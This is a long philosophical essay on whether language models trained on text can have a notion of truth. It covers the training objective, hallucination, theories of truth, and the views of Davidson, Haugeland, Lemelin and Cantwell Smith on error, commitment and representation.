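# Whether Language Models Trained on Text Can Have a Notion of Truth

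## What it could mean for a language model to have a notion of truth

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers build one by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of numerical settings, until the program predicts human writing well. Much of what these models produce is true. For example, any current model will answer Paris when asked for the capital of France. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a system built this way has any notion of truth, or whether it only reproduces sentences that are true because the people who wrote its training texts were mostly right.

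Shanahan (2022) wrote in *Talking About Large Language Models* that a bare model has "no notion of truth or falsehood". Researchers also disagree about the related question of whether models can understand language. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, report a 2022 survey of 480 specialists in language processing, in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense and 49% disagreed. Some of the disagreement about truth is real, but some of it arises because "a notion of truth" can mean at least four things.

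### How developers train a language model

Language models don't operate on words directly. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokenizer of GPT-4, to take an example from Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Given a run of tokens, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. After "The cat is on the", a good model puts a high probability on "mat". To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps, so for three tokens:

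P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

Training starts from random parameters, so the model's first predictions are no better than chance. The training program takes a stretch of text from a huge collection, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this step an enormous number of times. Nobody needs to mark the texts as true or false, because the correct next word is the one that occurs in the text (Vassar College lecture slides, 2025). A model with only this training is called a base model.

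Shanahan illustrates the consequence with some prompts. A model will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", a prompt about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". All of these are the same next-token prediction task, but a human reader takes the first answer as a fact about the real Moon, the second as a fact about a novel, and the third as hardly a claim at all.

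### What the training objective rewards

The training program scores each prediction by its log loss, or cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out the standard definition, in which training minimises the sum of these losses over every token in the collection.

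Suppose that many texts in the collection begin "Seen from the Moon, the Great Wall of China is". In 70% of them the next word is "visible", a popular falsehood, and in 30% it is "invisible". Let q be the probability that the model gives to "visible", with the remainder going to "invisible". The expected loss is then

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

and its slope is zero where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which means at q = 0.7.

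| Probability given to the falsehood | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.23 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

A model that is nearly certain of the truth does about five times worse than one that matches the rate at which people repeat the falsehood. It even does worse than a model that is nearly certain of the falsehood. If 95% of the texts had denied the claim, the objective would have pushed the probability of "visible" down to 0.05. The objective rewards matching the text, so it rewards truth only to the extent that the text is true.

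A model can use context to predict which claim a document will make. Suppose travel brochures always print "visible" and astronomy textbooks always print "invisible". A model that can tell the two kinds of document apart can bring its loss close to zero by predicting the word each kind uses, and the improvement comes entirely from information about who is writing. Representing which claims are true might also help a model, since that could make some texts easier to predict. But such a representation reduces log loss only where it improves the predictions.

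Real models also generalise instead of just counting, so the arithmetic may not hold for them. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. In one condition, all the incorrect solutions followed the same false rule. When correct and false solutions were equally common, models of every size, from 3.5 million to about 3 billion parameters, gave the correct solution roughly half of the probability. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. When 80% did, it preferred the false solution in 90% of comparisons.

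When each wrong solution contained a random mistake, a model with 86 million parameters put 59% of the probability on the correct solution, compared with the 50% that pure frequency matching predicts. Training therefore produced a modest preference for the truth when the errors were unpredictable, but in most of these experiments it produced none when the errors formed a system. Models did favour the correct answers over one false rule of a different construction, for reasons that are still unknown. Krestnikov concludes that within these settings the objective contains no inherent "truth compass", and makes no claim about production models, which are far larger.

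Even if every training text is true, a well-trained base model should be expected to produce errors, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their simplest case is the arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, which no one could work out from patterns in the data. A model can easily learn the form of a birthday from text without learning which date belongs to which person. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with openly available parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

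A trained model may contain more than word frequencies. Millière and Buckner warn against the "Redescription Fallacy", which is arguing that a system can't have some capacity because its workings can be described in simpler terms. A piano can be described as hammers striking strings, but it still produces harmony. We know from the objective what training selects for, but which mechanisms result is an empirical question, and they could include one that separates true claims from false ones.

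### What post-training changes

Hardly anyone uses a base model without post-training, which is later training on instructions, human preferences or checked results. A textbook hosted by Stanford University divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference alignment and reinforcement learning for reasoning. The best-known method of preference alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Millière and Buckner describe it, people rank several responses to the same prompt by criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its responses high scores.

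Training on raters' judgments moves the target away from the raw text. Raters who know about the Great Wall will mark down the answer "visible", so the model can end up giving it much less often than the 70% in its training data. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but raters can only reward the truths they recognise. Shanahan thinks his account survives with a small amendment, which is that the model is now asked which likely continuations users and raters would most approve of. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, similarly holds that such training controls the output but leaves the model's core semantic capabilities largely unchanged, while acknowledging that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière disagree.

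This account fits less well when a program runs a model's code or checks its arithmetic, because the reward then doesn't depend on anybody's approval. Current training also draws on images and tools. But rewarding correct answers can still encourage guessing. Suppose a grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being correct scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so any guess that might be correct has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined grade this way.

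### Three theories of truth

This report has so far used "true" without defining it. That is harmless for most everyday claims, but arguments about language models sometimes depend on which theory of truth the writer has in mind.

According to the correspondence theory, a belief is true if and only if it corresponds to a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) describes a version in which the content of a true belief matches a piece of the world part by part. The belief that Paris is the capital of France is true because Paris and France exist and Paris is the capital of France. Without that fact, the belief would be false, no matter how many people held it.

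According to the coherence theory, a belief is true when it belongs to a suitably comprehensive system of beliefs that support one another. Truth is then a relation among beliefs, not between beliefs and the world. Coherence requires more than consistency, which is only the absence of contradiction. The theory seems to make it easier for a model trained on text to have a notion of truth, because a large collection of text supplies relations among sentences, but whether those relations are enough is disputed.

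According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deflationism (2021), deflationists think both theories mistakenly assume that truth has a nature for a theory to uncover. For deflationists, to say that "Paris is the capital of France" is true is just to say that Paris is the capital of France. Broadview Press' *Introduction to Metaphysics* (2021) describes the word "true", on this view, as redundant or a mere linguistic convenience. The word is useful because it lets a speaker endorse everything a witness said without repeating the testimony.

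The question about language models remains even if deflationists are right that truth has no nature, which would leave little for a model to have a notion of. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) accepts for the sake of argument that the word "true" has only this thin role, and points out that we still have to explain why some ways of producing claims succeed and fail in regular patterns. For example, a calibrated scale and a rumour can both yield a correct weight, and a deflationist can still ask why the scale is more reliable.

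### Four things the question can mean

Containing a sentence, encoding it, believing it and checking it are four different things. A printed book can contain "The capital of France is Paris", a language model can encode it, a person can believe it, and someone who knows she might be wrong can check it.

A model's *truth-evaluable output* is a sentence it produces that is true or false, whether or not the model has any view on the matter. A sentence printed in a book can be true in the same way. Some output needs interpretation first. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) observes that if a model outputs only the word "Paris", one must map it to the proposition that Paris is the capital of France before asking whether it is true. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller deny that a system with access only to linguistic form connects with what people use the words to talk about.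 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen answer that a word's history can give it reference even when a model uses it. This dispute concerns truth-evaluable output, as does the proposal that a sentence gets its content, or its truth, from its relations to other sentences. Whichever side is right, it remains open whether anything inside the model is sensitive to truth, because books contain true sentences too.

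A *truth-tracking state* is an internal state that varies with whether a claim is true, across topics and wordings, and not merely with how often people make the claim. A model with such a state would be in one kind of state when processing "The capital of France is Paris" and another when processing "The capital of France is Lyon", and would show the same contrast between true and false claims about chemistry, sport and the Great Wall. Popular falsehoods are the most important tests because people often repeat them even though they are false. Researchers look for truth-tracking states with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal activity. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) trained probes to sort statements into true, false and neither. Such work concerns truth-tracking states, as does any attempt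 to use a model's consistency to find out which claims it represents as true.

A system can produce a true sentence without tracking the truth. Reynolds gives the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A calibrated instrument can produce that sentence, and so can a text-only model, because 3.2 is the sort of figure that laboratory reports contain. The sentence has the same truth conditions in both cases, but only the instrument's reading would have been different if the sample had contained more lead. (Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more broadly, for patterned support that can come from tools, records and reviewers as well as from the model.) Training alone cannot make a model track changes that happen after training ends. If France moved its capital to Lyon tomorrow, a finished model without access to news would still encode Paris as the capital.

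A belief is a *truth-governed state*, meaning that it counts as defective if it is false. Someone who believes that Lyon is the capital of France has made a mistake, even if she never finds out and the belief never harms her, whereas a novelist who imagines Lyon as the capital has not. Being truth-governed differs from tracking because it depends on the standard that applies to a state, not on how the state varies. A belief can therefore be truth-governed and still track very badly, as beliefs about lucky numbers do.

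It is hard to say which standard applies to a language model. The model that gives the Great Wall falsehood a probability of 0.7 has reached the best possible score on its training objective, so by that standard nothing is wrong with it. It is defective only if its state has the job of representing the wall, and we can't tell that from a description of log loss alone. The strongest argument that it does have this job is that if training keeps or discards a model's states according to whether they fit the world, then fitting the world may be what those states are for. Both this argument and Shanahan's denial that bare models have beliefs are about truth-governed states. Shanahan allows that a model "encodes" knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but he thinks a system can't have beliefs about the world unless it can update them appropriately on evidence from the world.

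The person who checks also has a *grasp of truth*, the ability to distinguish how things are represented from how they are, and to treat the second as deciding whether the first is right. She remembers reading that the capital is Paris, considers that her memory or the book might be wrong, looks it up in a reliable source, and lets what she finds settle the matter. Donald Davidson and John Haugeland, two American philosophers, discuss this ability when they write about the capacity to be wrong. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith discusses it too, and adds that a thinker must be committed to the world her thoughts are about. Tests of whether a model gives up a claim when the world contradicts it also bear on grasp, although a model might revise its answers correctly in some simpler way.

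A speaker can grasp truth without caring about it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) applies this definition to language models and proposes an index to measure it. A salesman who can tell true claims from false ones but doesn't bother to is indifferent in one sense, while a printing press is indifferent only in the sense that it can't tell them apart. Measuring how loosely a model's assertions follow its internal estimates of what is true doesn't by itself show which of the two the model resembles.

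Even careful writers often slip from one of the four senses to another. Shanahan mainly argues that a bare model has no means of comparing its words with an external reality, which is a claim about grasp and the conditions for belief. He then adds that the model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot be sensitive to the truth of the sequences it predicts. This second claim is about truth-tracking states, and it doesn't follow from the first, because the mercury in a thermometer is sensitive to temperature without grasping anything. The opposite slip is to conclude from a probe that separates true statements from false ones that the model knows when it is lying, even though lying requires much more than a state that varies with the truth.

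Distinguishing these senses does not settle every disagreement. It seems safe to say that a sentence can be true without anyone believing it, and that a state can track the truth without the system having any grasp of truth. It is much less clear whether a state can be truth-governed without such a grasp. People ordinarily say that dogs and small children have false beliefs, and few people suppose that a dog reflects on the difference between how it takes things to be and how they are. Davidson, however, held that only a creature that has the idea of being mistaken can have beliefs. If he was right, a language model without a grasp of truth has no beliefs, however well its internal states track the facts.

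## Davidson and Haugeland on the capacity to be wrong

Davidson argued, in essays collected in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), that only a creature with the idea of being mistaken can have beliefs. If he is right, dogs and infants have none, and a language model would need much more than accurate output to have any. Haugeland reached a related requirement by asking what makes a claim's correctness depend on an object, and not just on what other people accept. Both arguments concern world-directedness, which a state or system has when its correctness depends on things outside it and its texts.

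### The argument from surprise

In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson imagines believing there is a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket, finding no coin and being surprised. A change of belief isn't enough for surprise, he argues, because he could have stopped believing in the coin without being surprised. He must also notice the contrast between his earlier and present beliefs, and so come to believe that the earlier one was false. That is a belief about a belief, so it requires the concept of belief. And because beliefs can be true or false, anyone with that concept also has the idea of a reality that doesn't depend on what they believe.

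This shows at most that surprise requires a grasp of truth. To show that belief requires one too, Davidson needs the further premise that anything with beliefs can be surprised. He supports it by pointing out that nothing can have just one belief. The philosopher Norman Malcolm had described a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat has gone up a maple. Most people would say the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. But the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and it is hard to make sense of the question whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. A belief about a tree depends on many others, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn. Davidson claims that a creature with that many beliefs must sometimes be surprised to find one of them false.

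He asserts this last premise more than he argues for it. A navigation program can record that a road is closed by replacing one entry in a large, connected map, without representing that it used to be wrong. Davidson would deny that the program has beliefs, but someone who thinks simpler creatures have them will want a reason. He seems to have been aware of the problem, since he put "argument" in quotation marks and admitted that critics could challenge it at several points.

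Davidson accepts that we predict animals quite well by attributing beliefs to them, but denies that this shows they have beliefs. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain one by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane and believed it could do so by turning left. This might be the best explanation he had, but it would be wrong, because the missile turns as it does thanks to designers who had that desire and those beliefs. One could similarly say that a language model writes that Paris is the capital of France because millions of people who believed it wrote so first. But Davidson also argued that the missile lacks the rich range of behaviour a thinking creature must have, and this argument is much weaker against a current language model.

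Information theorists call the log loss on a token its "surprisal". A high loss changes the model during training, but in Davidson's terms this is a change without surprise, because the training program adjusts the parameters and nothing in the model has to represent the difference between the old prediction and the new one. A trained model can write "I was wrong about that" in a conversation. It is an empirical question, which the coin example can't settle, whether those words express a recognised error or only a phrase that people use at such moments.

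### The triangle, step by step

Davidson thought that nobody could acquire the idea of being wrong without interacting with others. His explanation, which he called triangulation, starts with a single animal. A dog hears a bell, gets food, and soon salivates whenever the bell rings. It would also salivate if someone made the air near its ears vibrate or stimulated the right nerves, so its behaviour doesn't show that it is responding to the bell, as we naturally say, rather than to the vibration or the nerve activity. The nerve activity is the better candidate for the stimulus, because it occurs every time.

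Now suppose there are two creatures, a child who says "table" when there are tables about and an adult who hears her. The adult groups tables together, as the child does, and also groups together the child's utterances of "table". A line from the child to the causes of her response and a line from the adult to the causes of hers meet at the table, since neither is responding to the other's nerve endings. Davidson thinks the question of what the child is responding to has no answer until a second creature is there to respond as well. He insists in "The Second Person" (1992) that adding the adult is not a method for finding out the answer.

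In "The Emergence of Thought" (1997), Davidson uses the same triangle to explain error. Certain monkeys have different calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and a monkey that hears the eagle call takes cover even if it hasn't seen the eagle. Each animal has come to connect the others' reactions with things in their surroundings. Sometimes the call comes when there is no eagle, and the failed expectation introduces the possibility of getting things wrong.

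According to Davidson, the monkeys still have no idea of error, because without language they can't use the mismatch to form a judgment. Two speakers can make claims about the same object, understand each other's claims and disagree, and each can know that the other has that object in mind. Their agreement doesn't make a claim true. Davidson thinks communication gives speakers the idea of a shared world that either of them might be wrong about.

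This final step is the weakest. Davidson needs to show that no other route leads to the idea of objective truth, and he writes, "I confess I do not know how to show this." He offers an analogy instead. A person bolted to the ground can tell an object's direction but would have to move and take a second bearing to find its distance. For the idea of truth, he says, the second bearing comes from another speaker. But in the analogy, one person takes both bearings. A solitary animal could likewise find that what it sees disagrees with what it touches. If that were enough to give it some idea of error, language would not be the only way to acquire the idea.

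### The corner a text-trained model lacks

Davidson mentions computers only in passing, and declines to say whether anything other than their origin keeps them from being rational. But his triangle is easy to apply to language models. Its corners would be the model, the people who write and talk, and the things they write and talk about.

A base model trained only on text has a vast record of human reactions to tables and eagles, but no table or eagle ever affects it except through somebody's words. The missing corner is the shared object. The connection with people is also incomplete, because the authors of the training texts had finished writing before training began and can't react to anything the model does. Davidson held that sentences owe their meaning partly to their relations with other sentences and partly to their relations, direct or indirect, with the world through perception.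 Text supplies the first kind in abundance. (He also defended a coherence theory of truth and knowledge, which he later wished he could rewrite.)

Training produces an enormous number of failed expectations, but they are expectations about text. If a model expects "visible" in the sentence about the Great Wall and an astronomer has written "invisible", the expectation fails whether or not the astronomer is right.

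Conversation with a user restores some of what is missing, because the user reacts to the model's answer and the model's next answer depends on that reaction. It is less clear what they are both reacting to. The nearest cause they share is the text on the screen. A defender of the model could say that tables are a more distant common cause, since tables led people to write the training texts and the user may be looking at one now. Davidson can't dismiss this merely because the causal chain is long, since he himself chose the distant bell over the nearby nerves as the relevant cause. But he chose it because two creatures respond to bells in similar ways, and people disagree about whether a model's responses are similar to ours in the way that matters.

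Many current systems also take in images and run programs. When a model and a user look at the same photograph, or at the output of the same calculation, they are both responding to something other than a person's description. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest against a base model trained on text alone. A system with a camera can share an object with a user, but to have a notion of truth it would still have to treat a mismatch as a sign that somebody was wrong.

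### Chess and forbidden results

Davidson's triangle explains how two speakers can come to disagree, but it explains less about how a whole community could discover that it had been wrong. In "Truth and Rule-Following", from his book *Having Thought* (1998), Haugeland says that an account of objectivity fails if it can't make sense of "everyone being consistently wrong about something". Henry Jackman quotes the passage in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical essay on the book.

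Greetings don't pass the test, and they don't need to. If everybody took a bow to be the proper greeting, it would be the proper greeting. Similarly, if everybody usually says that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, then that is what people usually say. A base model's training objective scores it against facts of this sort. But everyone could be wrong about whether the wall is visible from the Moon.

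Haugeland uses chess to explain where the difference comes from. Chess has constitutive standards, which determine what counts as a rook or a bishop and what can happen to one. Any small object can serve as a bishop as long as the players hold it to the standards for bishops. Players need what Haugeland calls mundane skills to recognise the pieces, tell a diagonal from a straight line and make their moves. They also need constitutive skills to tell whether what they recognise accords with the standards.

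Mundane skills can't reveal a mistake by themselves. Jackman gives the example of someone who sees a distant cow and calls it a deer, then walks closer and calls it a cow. The two reports don't contradict each other, since "deer" might just be her word for deer and distant cows. They conflict only once we add the standard that deer don't turn into cows. Given that standard, if she looks closely several times and sees a cow each time, her report of a deer was an error.

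A chess player might see her bishop on a light square and, ten moves later, on a dark one. Bishops move only diagonally, so a bishop never changes the colour of its square. Her eyesight doesn't depend on this rule, so she can recognise a bishop on the wrong colour as easily as on the right one. Haugeland calls such a result conceivable but not possible, and says every domain of objects must have an "excluded zone" of results like it. If players could recognise only legal positions, seeing a legal one would give them no evidence about whether the game was in order.

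The player now has to do something about the bishop. She can look again and may find that the square is light after all. She may discover that in this unfamiliar set she has been mistaking a pawn for a bishop, and need to repair her skill at telling them apart. If the forbidden results keep coming however carefully she checks, she has to stop treating what is on the table as a game of chess. If she simply accepted both reports, the standard would rule nothing out, so looking at the board would no longer be a test. For the same reason, she can't drop the standard at the first sign of trouble; Haugeland says that when people revise their skills that casually, "all 'testing' is a farce".

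Haugeland concludes that there are objects only for someone committed to insisting on the standards. A chess player's report about a bishop can be wrong only if she refuses to accept certain combinations of reports, and if no report could be wrong, she wouldn't be dealing with an object at all. Her commitment doesn't create the piece of wood, which would still be there if everyone forgot chess. Haugeland extends this from games to ordinary things. If something seemed to go in and out of existence, or if only one person could ever see it, we would usually refuse to count it as real, and he thinks such refusals are part of taking things as things.

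### Giving a damn

A simple chess program also enforces the rules, rejecting every illegal position. Haugeland wouldn't have counted this as commitment, for a reason he had already given in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979): "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn" (quoted in Lemelin, *Haugeland's understanding*, 2025).

Haugeland's 1979 essay is about reading. One of its examples is a sentence about a raincoat that someone left in the bathtub "because it was still wet". A reader has to work out that the coat was wet, not the tub, and she can't do that with only a dictionary and a grammar. Stories require more of her, because much of what happens in them depends on guilt, folly or self-respect. Haugeland argued that these can matter only to someone who cares who she is over the course of a life, and that only such a being can read. But he wrote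 that machines lack personality "at present", so he wasn't claiming that no machine could ever read.

In Haugeland's later work this became existential commitment, a thinker's stake in whether her representations are true to the world. It includes being ready to give them up when they fail. His model is a scientist whose discipline has stopped working. She can hold on to it or help replace it, and because her profession is part of who she is, the choice puts her self-understanding at risk.

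The chess argument gives a good reason to think that a system which can be wrong about objects must hold some standards firmly, notice when results violate them, and respond by rechecking, repairing or giving up. But I don't think it shows that any of this has to matter to a self. Haugeland could reply that if the system has no personal stake, somebody else is insisting on the standards. When the chess program rejects a position, its programmers are the ones who care about the rules, much as the missile's designers were the ones who wanted to hit the aeroplane. That seems right for a program whose rules were written by hand, but less obviously right for a system that acquired its own checks in training, and Haugeland would need a further argument to cover that case. Cantwell Smith adopts both requirements, the readiness to give way and the personal stake.

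### Can the standards themselves be false?

Jackman agrees that recognition alone can't explain error, and that people have to hold on to some general beliefs to test their observations against one another. But he objects that, on Haugeland's account, the standards themselves can never be false, only unworkable, in which case people abandon them. A player can be wrong about where the bishop is, but if she changes the standards for bishops she has, in Haugeland's words, changed "the game itself".

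Haugeland's account works for chess, which people invented, but Jackman doubts that it works for cats. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined us discovering that everything we call a cat has always been a robot. If being an animal is one of our standards for cats, then on Haugeland's account we would have to say that there never were any cats. Jackman thinks we would more naturally say that cats had turned out not to be animals, which means that one of our standards was false all along. The history of science makes the problem worse. If Aristotle's physics had its own standards and those standards failed, then on Haugeland's view the Aristotelians were talking about objects that didn't exist, rather than making mistakes about the motion of stones.

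Haugeland has a partial defence, which is that a whole practice of dealing with objects can fail if the objects don't behave as it requires. This makes the objects independent in a real sense, because no community can make a practice work just by agreeing on it. But on this account people can learn only that their standards don't work, not that a particular standard was false and another one true of the same thing. Jackman instead lets standards be revised in the same way as everything else, which I find more convincing. This doesn't bring back the casual revision that Haugeland feared, since people can hold a standard stubbornly and still give it up as false when the evidence is overwhelming.

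The objection changes the test for a language model but doesn't make it easier. Firm commitment to fixed rules would no longer be enough, because a thinker who grasps truth would also have to accept that her own standards might misdescribe the objects. The objection also removes one bad argument against models. Haugeland took rationality to be constitutive of belief, which, read strictly, would mean that a model that contradicts itself has no beliefs. But as Jackman points out, practically everyone's beliefs contain inconsistencies. Davidson claimed, more modestly, that a believer must be roughly consistent, so people and models could contradict themselves occasionally and still have beliefs.

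### Lemelin's application to language models

Haugeland's 1979 essay was about programs that reasoned from rules and facts entered by hand and handled everyday language badly. Lemelin concedes that language models don't have this problem. When asked about the raincoat, ChatGPT said the coat was wet and explained why. The Winograd Schema Challenge long used such puzzles to test for common sense, and researchers now accept that language models have overcome it. Haugeland listed three abilities that come before caring: making sense of behaviour within a system of rules, drawing on common sense, and grasping how a whole situation bears on a sentence. Lemelin thinks current models appear to have all three.

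He still denies that they understand anything, based on a distinction he adapts from the philosopher Matthew Boyle. On an additive account, a system comes to understand by accumulating abilities, which developers might achieve by making models larger or adding modules. Some opponents of machine understanding also hold an additive view when they say that a model has the same machinery as a person and lacks just one special ingredient. On a transformative account, caring changes the nature of all the other abilities rather than being one more ingredient. Boyle had argued that reason changes human perception in this way, so that a person and an animal looking at the same tree exercise different capacities even though both see it.

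Lemelin argues that the same is true of reading. A caring reader and a language model may give the same answer about the raincoat, but they are doing different things, unlike a bird and an aeroplane, which both fly. For the model, he says, there is no raincoat to be right or wrong about. He borrows the notion of care from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who used it for the way of being of someone whose own existence is an issue for her. A biologist who cares in this sense follows the standards of her field, questions results that don't fit, and is prepared to find that the field's whole framework must be abandoned. On Lemelin's account, a language model has no world because it has no framework whose collapse would be a loss to it.

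If the transformative account is right, good performance on language tests can't show that a model understands, and adding a module for self-criticism wouldn't make it understand. This protects Haugeland's position from the success of language models, but Lemelin largely assumes that models don't care. His evidence is their indifference to what is at stake in a conversation. A critic who suspects that some future model does care would want to know what would count as a sign of it. Lemelin's description of the biologist suggests at least a partial answer, since an observer can check whether a model questions results that don't fit and gives up a framework that has failed.

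## Cantwell Smith's case that truth requires commitment to the world

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith (1950–2025) took over Haugeland's demand that a thinker must "give a damn" and said that it must give a damn about the world itself, as opposed to anybody's description of it. The book is about intelligence in general, but it bears on truth because Smith thought that a genuinely intelligent system must be able to tell how things appear from how they are, which is the core of a grasp of truth. He also thought that the system must care about the difference, a demand that is much harder to defend.

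### Registration as an achievement

Smith uses "registration" to mean finding the world intelligible as objects, properties and relations. Someone who looks out over a harbour registers boats, a pier and the distance between them. The AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s never had to do this, because programmers typed in a list of objects and the program reasoned about them with logic. Smith thought the programmers had already done the hard part. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a line from his book saying that seeing the world as made of objects is "an achievement of intelligence, not a premise on top of which intelligence runs".

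Programs that start from predefined objects fail in odd ways. Hauser, reviewing *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions the kind of medical program that might recommend treating an infected kidney by placing it in boiling water. Boiling would kill the infection, but the program lacks the information that it would also kill the patient. A programmer can add that fact, but other gaps will remain.

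Smith thought such gaps were inevitable because the world is richer than any set of categories. The number of islands in a bay, for example, depends on how much detail the counter includes, because some rocks show only at low tide and some outcrops join up underwater. Neural networks recognise images better than the older programs did, and Smith thought this was because they start below the level of concepts, with huge numbers of weak correlations among pixels.

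Language models are neural networks too, but the people who wrote their training text had already divided the world into boats, kidneys and islands. Mitchell says models receive the world "on a silver platter". Hauser describes the older programs as merely registering human registrations, and that description fits a base model fairly well.

Inheriting categories can't be a decisive objection, though, because people inherit most of theirs too. Few of us worked out for ourselves that there are electrons or mortgages. A child who learned the word "island" from her parents can later see a rock offshore and find that what she learned doesn't settle whether it counts as one. Borrowing a category does no harm as long as the borrower can find out where it doesn't fit, and Smith's other demands are largely about what someone needs to be able to do that.

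### The swapped USB stick

Suppose a user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, but just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick for another one. The computer copies the file onto the trickster's stick and carries on as usual, which suggests that it was not directed at the original stick.

*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes Smith's discussion of this case at length. Smith's complaint is that the computer can't distinguish "what is in the drive" from the particular stick that happens to be there. The user meant one particular stick, but the computer's instruction covered anything that fitted the description. The new stick fits it as well as the old one did, so nothing counts as an error for the computer.

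An engineer could catch this trickster by having the computer read the stick's serial number and refuse to copy if it has changed. But "the stick with this serial number" is only a longer description, and a better-equipped trickster could copy the number too. However many details the engineer adds, the computer is still checking whether something fits a description.

A person wouldn't spot a perfect duplicate either, so Smith can't be asking for better perception. The owner takes there to be a fact about which stick is hers, even when she can't tell by looking. She can ask who has been in the room, or remember that she left hers at work. If she learns of the swap a week later, she will say that the file went to the wrong stick, even though that stick passed every check at the time. Smith points out that, at the moment of copying, there need be no physical difference between the two cases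 within the computer's immediate causal reach. The difference may lie in the past or in another room. He thinks representation exists to keep a system accountable to "that which outstrips immediate causal coupling".

The USB example works well against a copy command but less clearly against a language model, which could read the story of the trickster and answer that the file is on the wrong stick. Smith would want to know whether that answer depends on the stick or only on how people talk about swapped objects, and we can't tell from the example.

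Smith had developed the idea behind the example in *On the Origin of Objects* (1996). According to Keer, he placed representation in a "middle distance" between direct causal contact and complete irrelevance. A driver who has parked round the corner is in this position. She can't see the car and it isn't currently affecting her, yet she can think about it, plan to return to it, and be wrong about whether it is still there. She wouldn't need to represent the car if she were in unbroken contact with it, and her thoughts wouldn't be about it if it had no bearing on anything she thought or did.

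This is why Smith thought the movement to fix AI by giving it a body and an environment was important but insufficient, since the computer is already in contact with the stick and that contact doesn't help. A camera would give a language model the shared object that Davidson's triangle requires, but on Smith's view it would only add more contact.

### Right about the model, wrong about the world

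Smith's interest in this gap goes back to his work on computer programs. In "The Limits of Correctness" (1985), he argued that proving a program correct shows only that it meets its specification. The specification depends on somebody's model of the world, and the proof can't show that the model is accurate. Suppose engineers prove that a lift controller never opens the doors between floors, using a specification in which every storey is three metres high. In a building with one taller storey, the proof is still valid, but the controller opens the doors between floors.

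Smith, in his posthumous last book, *Computational Reflections*, traces this confusion of models with what they model through much of computer science. One of his examples is a program with a variable for a lift's current floor. Programmers take the variable to be about the actual floor. On the standard theories, it is about the place in memory where the value is stored, because that is all the machine can reach. Suppose the memory holds a 4 while the lift is at the fifth floor. Nothing is wrong with the memory itself, so the error appears only when someone compares the 4 with the lift, which the standard theories leave out.

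When a representation conflicts with the world, the world should take precedence. Smith calls this deference, and *Computational Reflections* shows how easily one can get wrong what a representation should defer to. Suppose someone believes that an election is ten days away when it is eight days away. Her belief should defer to the actual date, so she is mistaken. A psychologist's report of what she believes should defer to her belief instead. If he reports that she believes the election is in eight days, he is wrong, even though it is in eight days.

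Smith doesn't apply this example to language models, but it fits a base model's training objective very well. The model's predictions are like the psychologist's reports, because the objective scores them by how well they match what people wrote about the Great Wall, not by whether they are true of the wall itself.

The same book describes a simple machine for adding binary numbers and then a faulty version that loses a carried digit. Considered purely as a mechanism, the faulty machine isn't wrong, since it goes from state to state exactly as built. It is wrong only by the standard of people who take its marks to stand for numbers and expect the results to be sums.

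### Reckoning, judgment and what judgment requires

Smith calls the kind of thing an adding machine does reckoning. A reckoning system manipulates representations that others can interpret, but it can't itself hold them accountable to what they represent. The abstract of his 2019 University of Copenhagen talk, *Reckoning and Judgment*, presents reckoning as one of two kinds of intelligence and predicts that systems with it will change the world, so he didn't mean the term as an insult.

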